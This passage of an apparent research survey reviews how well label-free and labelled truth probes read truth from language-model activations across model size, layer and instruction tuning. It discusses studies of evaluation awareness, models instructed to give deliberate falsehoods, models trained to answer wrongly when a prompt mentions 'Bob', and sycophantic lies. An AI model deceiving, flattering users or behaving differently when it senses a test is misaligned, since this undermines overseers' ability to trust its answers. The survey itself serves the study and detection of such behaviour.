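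That trend leaves out the Qwen models, which did not follow it. Chaudhary and colleagues excluded them because earlier work suggested that Qwen had seen benchmark data in training. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, included Qwen and found no sign that it had memorised these particular test prompts. The probes and test prompts were much the same as in the earlier study, but the results were very different:

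| Models, from smallest to largest | AUROC at the best layer |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5: 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B | 0.711, 0.791, 0.792, 0.690, 0.754, 0.730 |
| Gemma 2: 2B, 9B, 27B | 0.756, 0.660, 0.586 |
| Llama 3.2: 1B, 3B | 0.873, 0.694 |

The signal weakened with size in Gemma 2 and rose and fell in Qwen2.5. The highest score came from a model with 1 billion parameters. With 400 test prompts, sampling error is about 0.03 near chance, and choosing the best of several dozen layers inflates the score. Small differences between neighbouring models therefore mean little, but the decline in Gemma 2 is too large to dismiss on these grounds. Chaudhary and colleagues used five sizes of Gemma 3, so the trend may differ between generations of one family, and a general law relating the signal to model size looks unlikely.

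Even a clear trend would only show that labelled probes can detect the feature. Evaluation awareness would compete with truth only in a dataset where some prompts look like tests and others don't. If every prompt looks like a test, the feature hardly varies and $b$ is close to zero, however well the model can distinguish tests from other prompts. Evaluation awareness would also have to interact with the final "Yes" or "No", as the random words did, or the subtraction would remove it.

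### Deception probes on Gemma 3

The deception probes mentioned earlier, from *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, failed on the largest model, but the reason they failed is only weak evidence about competing features. In that paper, Sachin Kumar used four instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models. A system prompt told each model to answer questions honestly or with deliberate falsehoods, and Kumar trained a probe on labelled data to tell the two conditions apart. Kumar then had the models answer in eight unfamiliar styles, such as pirate talk and sarcasm.

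| AUROC | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled probe, original style | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Labelled probe, mean over eight new styles | 0.652 | 0.759 | 0.609 | 0.485 |
| Top component only, original style | 0.609 | 0.661 | 0.804 | 0.672 |

Kumar attributes the result in the second row to the probe's narrow training data, rather than to style overwhelming deception as models grow. He argues that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully and so lose the cues that the probe had learned. When he added four of the styles to the training data and tested new probes on the other four, the mean AUROC was 0.979 on the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 on the 27-billion-parameter one.

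Most of that recovery appeared without the new training data. For the second experiment, Kumar used layer 34 of the 27-billion-parameter model instead of layer 27. There, a probe trained only on the original style averaged 0.921 on the four test styles, compared with 0.485 in the first experiment. Adding the varied training data raised the average by just 0.062. The choice of layer probably explains much of the collapse, but something else may also have changed, because the equivalent score on the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 0.78 to 0.92 and Kumar reports no change of layer there. Either way, the largest model still carried a signal that worked across styles.

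Training on several styles could backfire without labels. A labelled probe learns to ignore style because style doesn't predict the labels. With PCA on single statements, adding styles increases the variance due to style, so style competes more strongly with truth. Contrast pairs would help if both statements in each pair had the same style, except where the effect of style depends on the answer.

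The last row of the table comes closest to measuring prominence by size. These probes used only the top principal component of the activations, so labels could be used for little more than deciding which end meant "deceptive". The recovered share, calculated from AUROC instead of accuracy, is 22 per cent at 1 billion parameters, 32 at 4 billion, 61 at 12 billion and 34 at 27 billion. The labelled probe was almost perfect at every size, so changes in how well the models encoded the difference can't explain the rise and fall.

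However, these probes detect the instruction to deceive rather than falsehood. In 29 to 41 per cent of the supposedly deceptive answers, the model gave the correct answer despite its instructions, so these answers may not have been deceptive. On the two models where Kumar checked, the probe separated these correct answers from honest answers as well as it separated real lies from honest answers.

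## Which layers carry the truth signal, and how can a layer be chosen without labels?

For simple factual statements, the truth signal is usually clearest in the middle layers. But the best layer varies with the task, prompt and model, and no rule tested so far reliably finds it without labels.

Researchers often divide a language model's layers into three stages. Early layers mostly represent surface features such as wording, middle layers represent what the text means and whether it is true, and late layers prepare to predict the next word. If this is right, truth should become harder to read near the output, because the word that follows "Paris is in France." hardly depends on whether the sentence is true. The evidence is good for the early stage but mixed for the late one.

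### Early layers and negation

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) used labelled data to fit probes at every layer of four instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their main results come from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which has 32 layers. They used Marks and Tegmark's city statements and added harder tasks, such as checking equations or counting how many cities in a list are in Germany.

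On plain city statements, the probes were almost perfect from layer 8, a relative depth of 0.25. But on negated city statements, the same probes had an AUROC close to 0 at layers 4 to 10, so they ranked nearly every false negation above the true ones. By the middle layers, probes fitted on plain statements worked on both plain and negated statements.

Poulis and colleagues traced this to two directions. The general direction separates true from false whether or not the sentence contains "not". The polarity-dependent direction separates plain statements one way and negated statements the opposite way. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and the general one about 0.09. At layer 12 each explained about 0.33, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more. The same change appears in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions rotate until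 plain and negated statements line up. In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler had concluded from layer 12 alone that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace, but Poulis and colleagues argue that layer 12 is halfway through a transition.

### Truth is not always in the middle

Truth became readable in much later layers for equations than for city statements. A model can recall where Paris is, but it has to work out 37 + 15 before it can judge "37 + 15 = 52", and the calculation seems to take place in the middle and late layers. The signal for counting over a list of five cities also appeared late and was weak, with an AUROC of about 0.75 even for probes fitted on that task.

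A layer chosen with one prompt may also be a poor choice with another. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each equation, the signal for equations with one or two operations rose gradually and peaked in the final layers, whereas without the question it had appeared abruptly at an earlier layer. Probes fitted without the question also lost much of their accuracy on equations when the question was added, especially at the layers where the signal had first appeared.

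In these results, the truth signal shows little sign of fading near the output, at least for simple facts. The probes for city statements pointed in increasingly similar directions in the later layers. The performance of Maiya and colleagues' labelled probes also levelled off halfway through the network instead of declining. Both studies used instruction-tuned models, which often have to state a judgement, and this may be why the signal remains available in later layers.

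### Late layers and the model's answer

Burns and colleagues provide the main label-free evidence against using the last layer. They fitted CCS at every second layer of their six models, and on T5 and UnifiedQA it did better at the middle layers than at the end of the network. Both models have an encoder that reads the input, followed by a decoder that produces the output.

They also tried to mislead UnifiedQA by starting each prompt with absurd answers to other questions, such as the claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The figures are percentage accuracies averaged over ten datasets.

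| | Usual prompt | Misleading prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers | 80.4 | 70.9 |
| CCS on decoder activations | 81.0 | 73.5 |
| CCS on encoder activations | 82.1 | 83.8 |

The decoder probe lost nearly as much accuracy as the model's answers did, while the encoder probe lost none. Burns and colleagues took this as a sign that CCS can find knowledge missing from the output. However, a prefix with correct answers had much the same effect, so the unfamiliar text may have disrupted the model without leading it to imitate falsehoods. The two probes also differed in more than depth, because the proposed answer went into the encoder with the question for the encoder probe, but into the decoder for the decoder probe.

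Mallen and colleagues provide a stronger test with their models, which learned to answer wrongly when the prompt mentions Bob and correctly when it mentions Alice. They fitted labelled probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. In the middle layers, the probes mostly still indicated the correct answer. In later layers, some indicated the wrong answer that the model was about to give. This can happen because the correct answer on Alice's prompts is also the answer the model will give, so the labels can't distinguish the two.

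CCS and the top-component method rarely made this mistake at any layer. Their accuracy on Bob's prompts closely tracked their accuracy on Alice's, although their accuracy on Alice's was often low. Labelled probes in late layers are therefore at serious risk of picking up the model's coming output instead of the truth, while label-free probes appear to be at less risk. Mallen and colleagues' largest model had 12 billion parameters, and it is unclear whether label-free probes keep this advantage in larger models.

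### How the signal builds up and declines

A layer changes the residual stream in two ways. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block then transforms the vector at each token separately. If $h_\ell$ is the vector entering layer $\ell$, the next one is

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + a_\ell + f_\ell$$

where $a_\ell$ is the contribution of attention and $f_\ell$ that of the feed-forward block. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, used this sum to find out which part carries truth. The study covers 14 models from six families, none much larger than 3 billion parameters.

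The probe closely resembles the top-component method. Each pair has a true and a false sentence that differ in one content word, such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." Swapping "true" and "false" within a pair reverses the sign of its difference but doesn't change the top direction. Labels then set the probe's sign and identify the best layer. Building the pairs also requires knowing the facts, so the probe is label-free only in how it finds its direction.

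Both sentences end in a full stop, and the probe uses the activation at that token. Before the first layer, the two full stops have identical vectors, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. Any later difference must have arrived through attention, because feed-forward blocks can't move information between tokens. The study's design therefore partly guarantees its claim that attention builds the signal.

At the layer where truth was most readable, attention's contribution alone gave a higher AUROC than the feed-forward contribution in all 14 models. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, for example, the AUROC was 0.845 for attention and 0.734 for feed-forward. In four models the difference was below 0.03, the minimum that Vicidomini counts as real.

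After the peak, the feed-forward blocks make truth harder to read. In the same Qwen model, the AUROC normally falls from 0.793 to 0.712 over the next three layers, but it rose to 0.815 when Vicidomini set the feed-forward contributions in those layers to zero. In all nine models tested, this change made the AUROC 0.05 to 0.21 higher than in the unmodified model. Removing attention instead did not raise any model's AUROC by more than the sampling error.

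Vicidomini also removed only the part of each feed-forward block's contribution that lay along the truth direction, one layer at a time. This raised the AUROC in 17 of 18 tests, but by just 0.014 on average, a small part of the usual decline. Removing everything except that part lowered the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.03 in three models, so feed-forward blocks evidently do more than erase truth and also write information that later layers use.

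The truth direction is better described as changing from layer to layer. Vicidomini first found that feed-forward blocks start to write against the truth direction one layer after the peak. When he used directions fitted at other layers, the same reversal appeared one layer after each of those. In models whose feed-forward blocks process every token in the same way, attention consistently supported the existing direction while the feed-forward blocks opposed it. A probe fitted at one layer may therefore fail at another even though the second layer still encodes truth.

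### Negation at the best layer

A label-free probe can find the wrong direction even at a layer close to the peak. Vicidomini mixed pairs of plain sentences with pairs of negated ones and found the top direction at layer 15 of 28 in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. This direction had a cosine of 0.959 with the polarity-dependent direction and 0.157 with the general truth direction. A probe using it would classify one kind of sentence correctly and swap true and false for the other.

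The earlier calculation with truth and association explains why. The truth directions for plain and negated sentences had a cosine of −0.415 at layer 14, so

$$\frac{a^2 - b^2}{a^2 + b^2} = -0.415 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{b}{a} \approx 1.6$$

The competing feature was about 1.6 times as strong as the truth signal. Pairing each statement with its own negation would have cancelled this feature, but here each pair had either two plain sentences or two negated ones, so the subtraction did not remove it. The same layer would have looked excellent if tested only on plain sentences.

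### Does the peak move as models grow?

The position of the peak shows no common trend across the three families for which Vicidomini has more than one general-purpose size. The last column gives the recovered share, calculated from AUROC. The ceiling is a labelled probe on the same activations.

| Model | Layers | Peak layer | Relative depth | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 24 | 13 | 0.54 | 78% |
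| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 28 | 16 | 0.57 | 82% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 36 | 17 | 0.47 | 87% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 16 | 8 | 0.50 | 57% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 28 | 10 | 0.36 | 71% |
| Granite, 1B | 24 | 11 | 0.46 | 53% |
| Granite, 3B | 32 | 20 | 0.63 | 55% |

The peak came earlier in the larger Llama model and later in the larger Granite model. Across all 14 models, it lay between relative depths of 0.36 and 0.63. These positions are approximate because neighbouring layers often score almost the same. For some models, another table in the study gives a peak layer number that is one lower, which shifts the relative depth by 0.03 to 0.06.

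There is less evidence from larger models. Marks and Tegmark used layer 15 of 40 in LLaMA-2-13B, a relative depth of 0.38, but they chose it based on swapping experiments rather than probe accuracy. Maiya and colleagues found that their label-free probes began to work at an earlier layer in larger models of the same family, but this doesn't show that the best layer is also earlier. Nobody seems to have compared the best layers for a label-free truth probe across models from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

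The recovered share rises with model size in all three families, which makes it more interesting than the depth. This is a small version of the missing size comparison, because it tests a nearly label-free probe and a labelled one on the same simple statements. Sampling error alone is roughly 5 to 8 points of recovered share, so the individual increases in Qwen2.5 and Granite could be noise. Family also matters more than size here, since the smallest Qwen model has a higher share than the larger Llama model.

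### Why picking the best layer brings labels back in

Suppose a researcher fits a label-free probe at each of 80 layers, scores them all on 400 labelled questions and reports the highest accuracy. If every probe were guessing, each accuracy would have a standard error of 2.5 points. The highest would average about 57 per cent if the layers were independent and each probe were given whichever sign scored better. Neighbouring layers give similar answers, so the real figure would be lower, at about 55 per cent if the 80 layers were equivalent to ten independent ones.

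Vicidomini measured how much selecting the best layer inflates AUROC by shuffling the labels of 45 pairs and repeating the whole procedure. The best of 29 layers then had an average AUROC of 0.588, and its AUROC exceeded 0.664 in 5% of shuffles. The true labels gave 0.938, which is too high for selection to explain, but selection could easily produce an AUROC of 0.62 on a dataset of the same size.

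Separate test questions remove this inflation, but the labels still help decide what the probe finds. For example, a label-free probe might find truth at layer 35 and a professor's opinion at layer 60. Choosing layer 35 because it scores better uses the labels to reject the opinion, which the method was supposed to do without them. Choosing among 80 layers and two signs means picking one of 160 options, which takes about as much information as seven true-or-false labels provide. That is little information, but on a large model even a labelled probe needs few labels. The CCS results in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* rely on this kind of choice, so they show how CCS performs with some help from labels.

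### Choosing by the lowest loss

The obvious way to choose a layer for CCS without labels is to take the one with the lowest loss. Burns and colleagues used a version of this rule to choose between the last encoder layer and the last decoder layer of each model. For UnifiedQA, it selected the encoder layer, where CCS proved robust to the misleading prompts.

Loss is a poor guide to truth when another feature can also produce a low loss. Levinstein and Herrmann's CCS probes on LLaMA 30B, for example, had very low losses but near-chance accuracy. A layer where a random word or an opinion dominates could have a lower loss than the layer where truth is clearest.

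Overfitting can also bring the loss close to zero at every layer. A dataset of 600 contrast pairs has far fewer pairs than a typical activation has dimensions, so a linear probe can confidently and consistently fit almost any assignment of "true" and "false" to those pairs. Measuring the loss on new pairs would help with overfitting, but not with features other than truth that also give a low loss.

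### Choosing a fixed relative depth

A researcher can also fix a relative depth in advance, such as 0.5. This needs no labels from the model being tested and makes comparisons between sizes easy to reproduce. But it works only if the useful layers are at about the same relative depth in every model. In an 80-layer model, the peaks in Vicidomini's study would range from layer 29 to layer 50.

A difference of a few layers can matter a great deal, as it probably did for Kumar's deception probe on the largest Gemma 3 model. A fixed middle layer would also be too early to probe many equations. If the chosen depth suits one model size but not the next, the difference in results will look like an effect of size.

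Vicidomini tested whether the right layer could be chosen from a model's weights alone, without labels or text. For each layer, he compared the size of the weights that determine which tokens attention draws on with the size of those that determine what it outputs. In four models, the second became larger than the first at a relative depth of 0.61 to 0.75, well after most of the peaks in the truth signal. This crossover was close to the peak in only one model, so the rule doesn't locate the truth signal.

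### The earliest informative layer

Mallen and colleagues proposed taking the earliest layer that is nearly as good as the best one. Let $A_\ell$ be the AUROC at layer $\ell$ on labelled validation examples of the same kind as the training data, and $A_{\max}$ the highest value at any layer. A layer counts as informative if

$$A_\ell - 0.5 \geq 0.95\,(A_{\max} - 0.5)$$

and the rule selects the first layer that passes. For example, if the best layer has an AUROC of 0.90, the threshold is 0.88. When layer 14 reaches 0.885 and layer 20 reaches 0.90, the rule selects layer 14. Mallen and colleagues fall back on the middle layer if none qualifies, which happens only when no layer beats chance. Choosing early reduces the risk that the probe will follow the model's output.

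The rule needs labels, but they can come from easy questions on which people trust the answers. Mallen and colleagues chose layers this way, fitted probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. CCS and the top-component method each recovered 54 per cent of the gap between a probe that had learned Bob's errors and one that had learned the truth. The best labelled method recovered 75 per cent. When they fitted the label-free probes on hard questions as well as easy ones, recovery fell to 15 per cent for CCS and 36 per cent for the top-component method, so a good layer rule evidently can't make up for less suitable data.

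Choosing an early layer can also go wrong. On the plain city statements of Poulis and colleagues, the rule would probably select layer 8 or earlier, because the labelled probes are almost perfect there. At those layers, however, the same probes label true negated statements as false and false ones as true. Adding negations to the validation examples would rule those layers out, because a probe that is right on the plain half and reversed on the negated half scores about 0.5 overall.

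Poulis and colleagues examined another rule, which selects the layer where the gap between the average activations for true and false statements is largest relative to the spread within each group. It also needs labels, and it selected different layers for different tasks.

### Averaging over layers

Averaging the scores of probes from many layers avoids having to choose one layer, but the probes' signs must match first. Researchers can align the signs without labels by flipping any probe that mostly disagrees with its neighbours. They must still determine which sign means "true" for the whole set.

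Averaging the probes' outputs across layers helps only if most of the probes track truth. Suppose the probes at 30 layers track truth and those at 50 track an opinion, all with equal confidence. Wherever the two disagree, the average matches the opinion, so if the opinion is unrelated to truth, the average will be right half of the time. A probe from any one of the 30 layers would always be right.

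Combining layers helps little, even when labels determine how to combine them. In three tests on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, Vicidomini's classifiers that used the model's whole depth differed from the best single layer by −0.015, +0.015 and +0.019 AUROC. Wu and Wei's CC++, which also combines layers, lost nearly all of its lead on the largest models.

Mallen and colleagues used the probe scores from every layer to detect anomalies. They measured how unusual each set of scores was compared with those on Alice's easy questions. This method distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an average AUROC of 0.90 using CCS scores and 0.91 using top-component scores. It can flag answers that may be unreliable, but it doesn't indicate which answer is true.

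For factual statements, a reasonable compromise is to average over relative depths of 0.4 to 0.6 and to fix that range before seeing results. This range contains the peak for 12 of Vicidomini's 14 models and would cover layers 32 to 48 of an 80-layer model. Nobody seems to have tested this approach with label-free probes on large models, and it would probably miss much of the signal for arithmetic.

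## What does instruction tuning change?

Instruction tuning usually makes truth easier to read from a model's activations, with or without labels. For simple facts, the truth direction hardly changes. The evidence for probes trained without labels is limited and comes mostly from models released by 2022. One of those models is a partial exception to the improvement, even though its developers had trained it on nearly all of the test datasets.

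### UnifiedQA and T0 compared with T5

Burns and colleagues tested T5 and two models that other developers had fine-tuned from it: UnifiedQA, trained on question answering, and T0, trained on many kinds of tasks written as prompts. They also tested GPT-J, a base model from a different developer, for comparison. The figures are averages over ten datasets, and "own answers" are the model's direct answers with no solved examples in the prompt.

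| | T5 | UnifiedQA | T0 | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own answers | 58.8% | 80.4% | 90.5% | 56.0% |
| CCS, fitted on one dataset at a time | 71.5% | 82.1% | 77.6% | 61.7% |
| CCS, fitted on all ten together | 72.7% | 84.8% | 84.8% | 62.1% |
| Top-component method | 68.3% | 78.8% | 65.3% | 60.8% |
| Supervised ceiling | 84.6% | 89.8% | 90.5% | 78.1% |
| Recovered share, CCS on one dataset | 62% | 81% | 68% | 42% |
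| Recovered share, CCS on all ten | 66% | 87% | 86% | 43% |
| Recovered share, top component | 53% | 72% | 38% | 38% |

From T5 to UnifiedQA, CCS accuracy rose 10.6 points, while the ceiling set by a labelled probe rose only 5.2. If the share CCS recovered had stayed at 62 per cent, the higher ceiling would have raised its accuracy to 74.7 per cent. The remaining 7.4 points of the gain came from CCS recovering a larger share.

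The labelled probe on T5 was also more accurate than UnifiedQA's own answers (84.6 against 80.4 per cent). T5's activations therefore already held most of the information needed to answer the questions, and fine-tuning mainly taught the model to use it in its output. Learning new facts probably contributed little, because four of the ten datasets ask about the sentiment or topic of a text in the prompt, and most of the others test inference or common sense.

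T0 is harder to interpret because its developers trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test examples. Its own answers matched the supervised ceiling, but the top-component method recovered a smaller share than on T5. A related method, which looks for a direction that splits the pairs into two clusters, reached 79.0 per cent on T0, a recovered share of 72 per cent. Truth evidently formed clear clusters in T0's activations, but the direction separating them often wasn't the direction of greatest variance.

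Fitting CCS on all ten datasets raised its accuracy by 7.2 points on T0 but only 1.2 on T5. The accuracy rose plausibly because a competing feature in one dataset, such as topic, is unlikely to give a low CCS loss on the other nine. The probe's location may also matter, since the lowest-loss rule selected the last decoder layer for T0 but the last encoder layer for T5 and UnifiedQA.

The recovered share rises by 19 points from T5 to UnifiedQA, but T5 and GPT-J differ by 20 points without instruction tuning. The gap is even larger between RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which Burns and colleagues fine-tuned on the same sentence-pair dataset. CCS recovered 41 per cent on RoBERTa and 79 per cent on DeBERTa. The UnifiedQA result therefore fits the idea that tuning makes truth more salient, but a single pair of models can't establish it.

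### How well does a random probe do?

A probe with random weights gives a direct way to measure salience. Suppose that truth accounts for a share $s$ of the total variance in the pair differences, and that the rest is spread over many directions. If labels fix the sign of a random direction, its average accuracy is roughly

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{s}}{\pi}$$

That is 53 per cent when truth accounts for 1 per cent of the variance, 60 per cent when it accounts for 10 per cent, and 67 per cent when it accounts for 25 per cent. If tuning makes truth more salient, random probes should do better on the tuned model than on its base model.

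Fabien Roger tested random probes on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a labelled probe reached at least 90 per cent accuracy. The random probes did far better than guessing, and trained CCS probes beat them, but not by a huge margin. An untrained probe would therefore achieve some of the recovered share in the table. For example, with a ceiling of 90 per cent, a random probe with 67 per cent accuracy has a recovered share of about 42 per cent.

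Roger also fitted CCS twenty times, with each new direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly over the twenty rounds, especially on UnifiedQA, where it went from 92 to 91 per cent after the first direction was excluded. A label-free method could therefore find many different directions on this model. They are probably partial views of one signal, because removing the single difference-in-means direction reduced the accuracy of both CCS and labelled probes to about 50 per cent. This drop is partly expected from linear algebra, because a linear classifier usually fails once two groups have the same mean.

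These experiments don't isolate the effect of tuning, because UnifiedQA and GPT-J also differ in architecture and training data. GPT-J was also at a disadvantage in the original tests. Roger found that CCS did much worse on GPT-J when distracting text followed the answer, and that probing an earlier layer helped a lot. Running random probes on T5 and UnifiedQA would be a better test of salience.

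### Harmful and safe statements after tuning

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* applies a label-free probe, a variant of CCS that separates harmful statements from safe ones, to more recent models. The probe was more accurate on tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) than on the base versions. It also accepted or rejected both statements in a pair less often, and its results varied less from layer to layer.

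Sadiekh and colleagues describe the direction of change but don't give accuracies for each model, so it is hard to tell how large this effect is. They compare 157 layers from base models with 190 from tuned ones, a total of 347, but the large models have only 239 layers in total, so it is unclear how they counted layers across datasets.

The tuned group also includes Llama Guard, which Meta trained to detect harmful content, so a harm probe would be expected to work well on it regardless of how tuning affected truth probes. Results also improved for small models tuned on hate speech and similar material, which suggests that training on the tested property matters more than learning to follow instructions.

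The consistency scores moved towards their ideal values even on the control dataset, where a meaningless string replaces "not". This removes most of the opposition in meaning, so some of the improvement may come from more regular probe scores rather than better separation of harmful and safe statements.

### The direction for simple facts

If instruction tuning increases probe accuracy, it may have created a new truth direction or improved the separation between true and false statements along an existing one. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested this with difference-in-means probes, using labelled data. They compared base models with versions that had only supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and with fully tuned Instruct models. Each prompt contained two true and two false statements with their labels, followed by a new statement to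 judge, and the probes used the activation at the last token.

In both Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, the truth directions of the base and tuned models were very similar. The table shows how well a direction from one version of Llama worked on another. The probe for each row was fitted on the other five datasets.

| Test statements | Base probe on base model | Instruct probe on Instruct model | Base probe on Instruct model |
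|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1% | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish translations | 97.2% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors | 92.7% | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Animals | 97.2% | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Chemical elements | 92.0% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| Miscellaneous facts | 77.1% | 82.5% | 80.9% |
| Mean | 89.5% | 92.7% | 93.2% |

The base model's probe worked as well on the Instruct model as the Instruct model's own probe. On city statements, it scored nearly 15 points higher on the Instruct model than on the base model. Since the probe was the same in both tests, tuning must have changed the activations, either by moving true and false statements further apart along the probe's direction or by positioning them better relative to its cut-off. AUROC would distinguish the two because it doesn't depend on the cut-off.

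Du and colleagues also added the base model's direction to the tuned models' activations to change their "TRUE" and "FALSE" answers. The base model's direction worked about as well as each tuned model's own direction, and slightly better in 11 of 12 comparisons.

Unlike the truth direction, the refusal direction changed a great deal with tuning. Adding the Instruct model's own refusal direction made it refuse every harmless request in the test, but adding the base model's made it refuse only 8 per cent. The similarity of the truth directions therefore isn't just a consequence of starting from the same weights.

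However, these directions may partly represent the answer the model is about to give. The last token comes immediately before "TRUE" or "FALSE", and the four solved examples lead both versions to perform the same task. A direction for "about to answer TRUE" would transfer just as well as one for truth. Mallen and colleagues separated truth from the model's answer by training models to answer wrongly when a prompt mentioned Bob, but Du and colleagues' experiment has no such condition.

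### Sycophantic answers move away from factual truth

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict this result. Ying and colleagues found that post-training, meaning all tuning after pretraining, reorganises how models represent truth. Their labelled probes covered definitions, everyday facts, logic, fiction, ethics and sycophantic lies.

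To collect the sycophantic lies, the researchers asked a model science and mathematics questions and recorded its answers. They then asked again, adding an invented biography of an expert who preferred a particular answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. In the matching honest example, the expert preferred the model's original answer and the model kept it. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe can't identify the lie from agreement alone.

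In the base versions of Llama 8B and 70B, probes fitted on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74. In the tuned versions, this fell to 0.59 for 8B and 0.62 for 70B. Probes fitted on sycophantic examples, or on all kinds of truth together, still worked well in the tuned models, so these models still encoded the difference between sycophantic lies and the truth.

Ying and colleagues also compared the probes' directions. For two probes with weights $w_A$ and $w_B$, and test activations with covariance $\Sigma$, they used

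$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

This measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Unlike ordinary cosine similarity, it gives little weight to directions along which the activations hardly vary. It explained 98 per cent of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56 per cent for ordinary cosine similarity. The factual and sycophancy probes were less alike in the tuned models by this measure too.

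The two studies mostly measure different things. Du and colleagues compared the direction for simple facts between a base model and its tuned version. Ying and colleagues compared the factual direction with the sycophancy direction within each model. If Du and colleagues are right that the factual direction stays in place, then tuning moves the sycophancy direction. Testing a base model's sycophancy probe on the tuned model would show whether it does.

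Some of the sycophantic "lies" may also reflect real changes in what the model represents as true, which a factual probe should not flag. The biographies describe professors and senior researchers, and a model might reasonably give up an uncertain answer when such a person disagrees. Llama 70B changed its answer in 8.5 per cent of cases, more often when it had been less confident. Ying and colleagues got similar results using only cases where the original answer was correct, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

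The result also depends on how the probe is fitted. In two Qwen2.5 models, the separation between sycophantic lies and other falsehoods grew after tuning only when Ying and colleagues penalised large probe weights much more strongly. The Llama results are therefore better evidence that tuning can have this effect than that it generally does.

They also found that the best layer was the same in every base model and its tuned version, but that accuracy fell more sharply in the late layers of the base models. A comparison at a fixed late layer will therefore favour the tuned model. This may have put GPT-J at a disadvantage, since Burns and colleagues read its last layer. It may also explain part of the harmful-statement result, which pools all layers. The tuned models could do well at more layers there without doing better at their best layer.

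### Fewer labels after tuning

Wu and Wei provide the best measurements of how much tuning helps a labelled probe. They applied their last-token truth probe to OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, before and after each stage of tuning. The stages were supervised fine-tuning and then preference tuning, which trains the model to favour the better of two answers. The final models were the Instruct version at 7 billion parameters and the Think version at 32 billion.

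Probe error fell at every number of labels. With a million labels, it fell from 0.111 to 0.096 on the smaller model and from 0.072 to 0.062 on the larger one, about 14 per cent in both cases. All of this gain appeared after supervised fine-tuning.

The gain was considerably larger with a thousand labels. The middle column below shows the calculated result if tuning had lowered the error at a million labels without changing the shape of the learning curve.

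| OLMo 3 model | Base, 1,000 labels | Expected if only the lowest error changed | Measured after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.14 to 0.16 |
| 32B | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.10 to 0.11 |

Most of the improvement with a thousand labels therefore came from the probe finding a good direction sooner. Preference tuning lowered the error slightly on the 7-billion-parameter model, from 0.16 to 0.14, but not on the larger one.

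Qwen2.5 shows the same pattern at all seven sizes. With 100,000 labels, the error on each Instruct model was 0.60 to 0.87 times the error on its base model. The fitted number of labels needed to get halfway from chance to the lowest error fell about 18-fold, and for the 7-billion-parameter model it fell from roughly 100 to 6. The figure of 6 is an extrapolation, but a large reduction seems clear.

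Two tuned models with 27 billion parameters, one from the Qwen3.5 series and one from the Qwen3.6 series, had errors of 0.036 and 0.037, slightly above the expected 0.032. The expected value comes from extending a line fitted to base models with at most 9 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence that tuning can make truth harder for probes to detect.

### Knowledge, format or salience?

Learning more facts could explain the improvement with a million labels. By the earlier calculation linking learned facts to probe error, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model would need to have learned 56 per cent of the facts instead of 53. But such a small gain can't explain why probes need so many fewer labels.

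Du and colleagues' other experiments also suggest that tuning doesn't change where most factual knowledge is stored. They adapted Marks and Tegmark's swapping experiment to map which tokens and layers were influential. The maps for base and tuned Llama models were almost identical, with correlations of at least 0.97. Activations from the base model usually still worked when inserted into the tuned model, but activations from the tuned model often failed in the base model. The tuned model evidently keeps the old representations and adds some that the base model can't use.

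Familiarity with the format is a more serious possibility. Wu and Wei present each statement as a message from a user, in the same template for base and tuned models. The tuned models were trained extensively on conversations, whereas a base model may not treat the message as something to evaluate. Du and colleagues' prompts include four solved examples that demonstrate the task, and average probe accuracy differed by only 3 points between base and tuned models. Their statements are also easier, so the small difference isn't decisive.

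Adding solved examples to the prompt could help separate the effect of format from other effects of tuning. Researchers could fit label-free and labelled probes on a base model and its tuned version, with and without the examples. If the examples removed most of the difference between the models, tuning would mainly have taught the model when to evaluate a statement. If a large difference remained, tuning would have made truth more salient even when the examples made the task clear. Every test question should use the same examples, so that they don't give away individual answers.

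Greater salience would explain why the recovered share was higher on UnifiedQA and why probes needed fewer labels on OLMo 3 and Qwen2.5. It also fits the earlier result that a character's opinion misled label-free probes less easily on instruction-tuned T5. But the OLMo 3 and Qwen2.5 probes still used some labels, so those results don't show that probes would work there without any.

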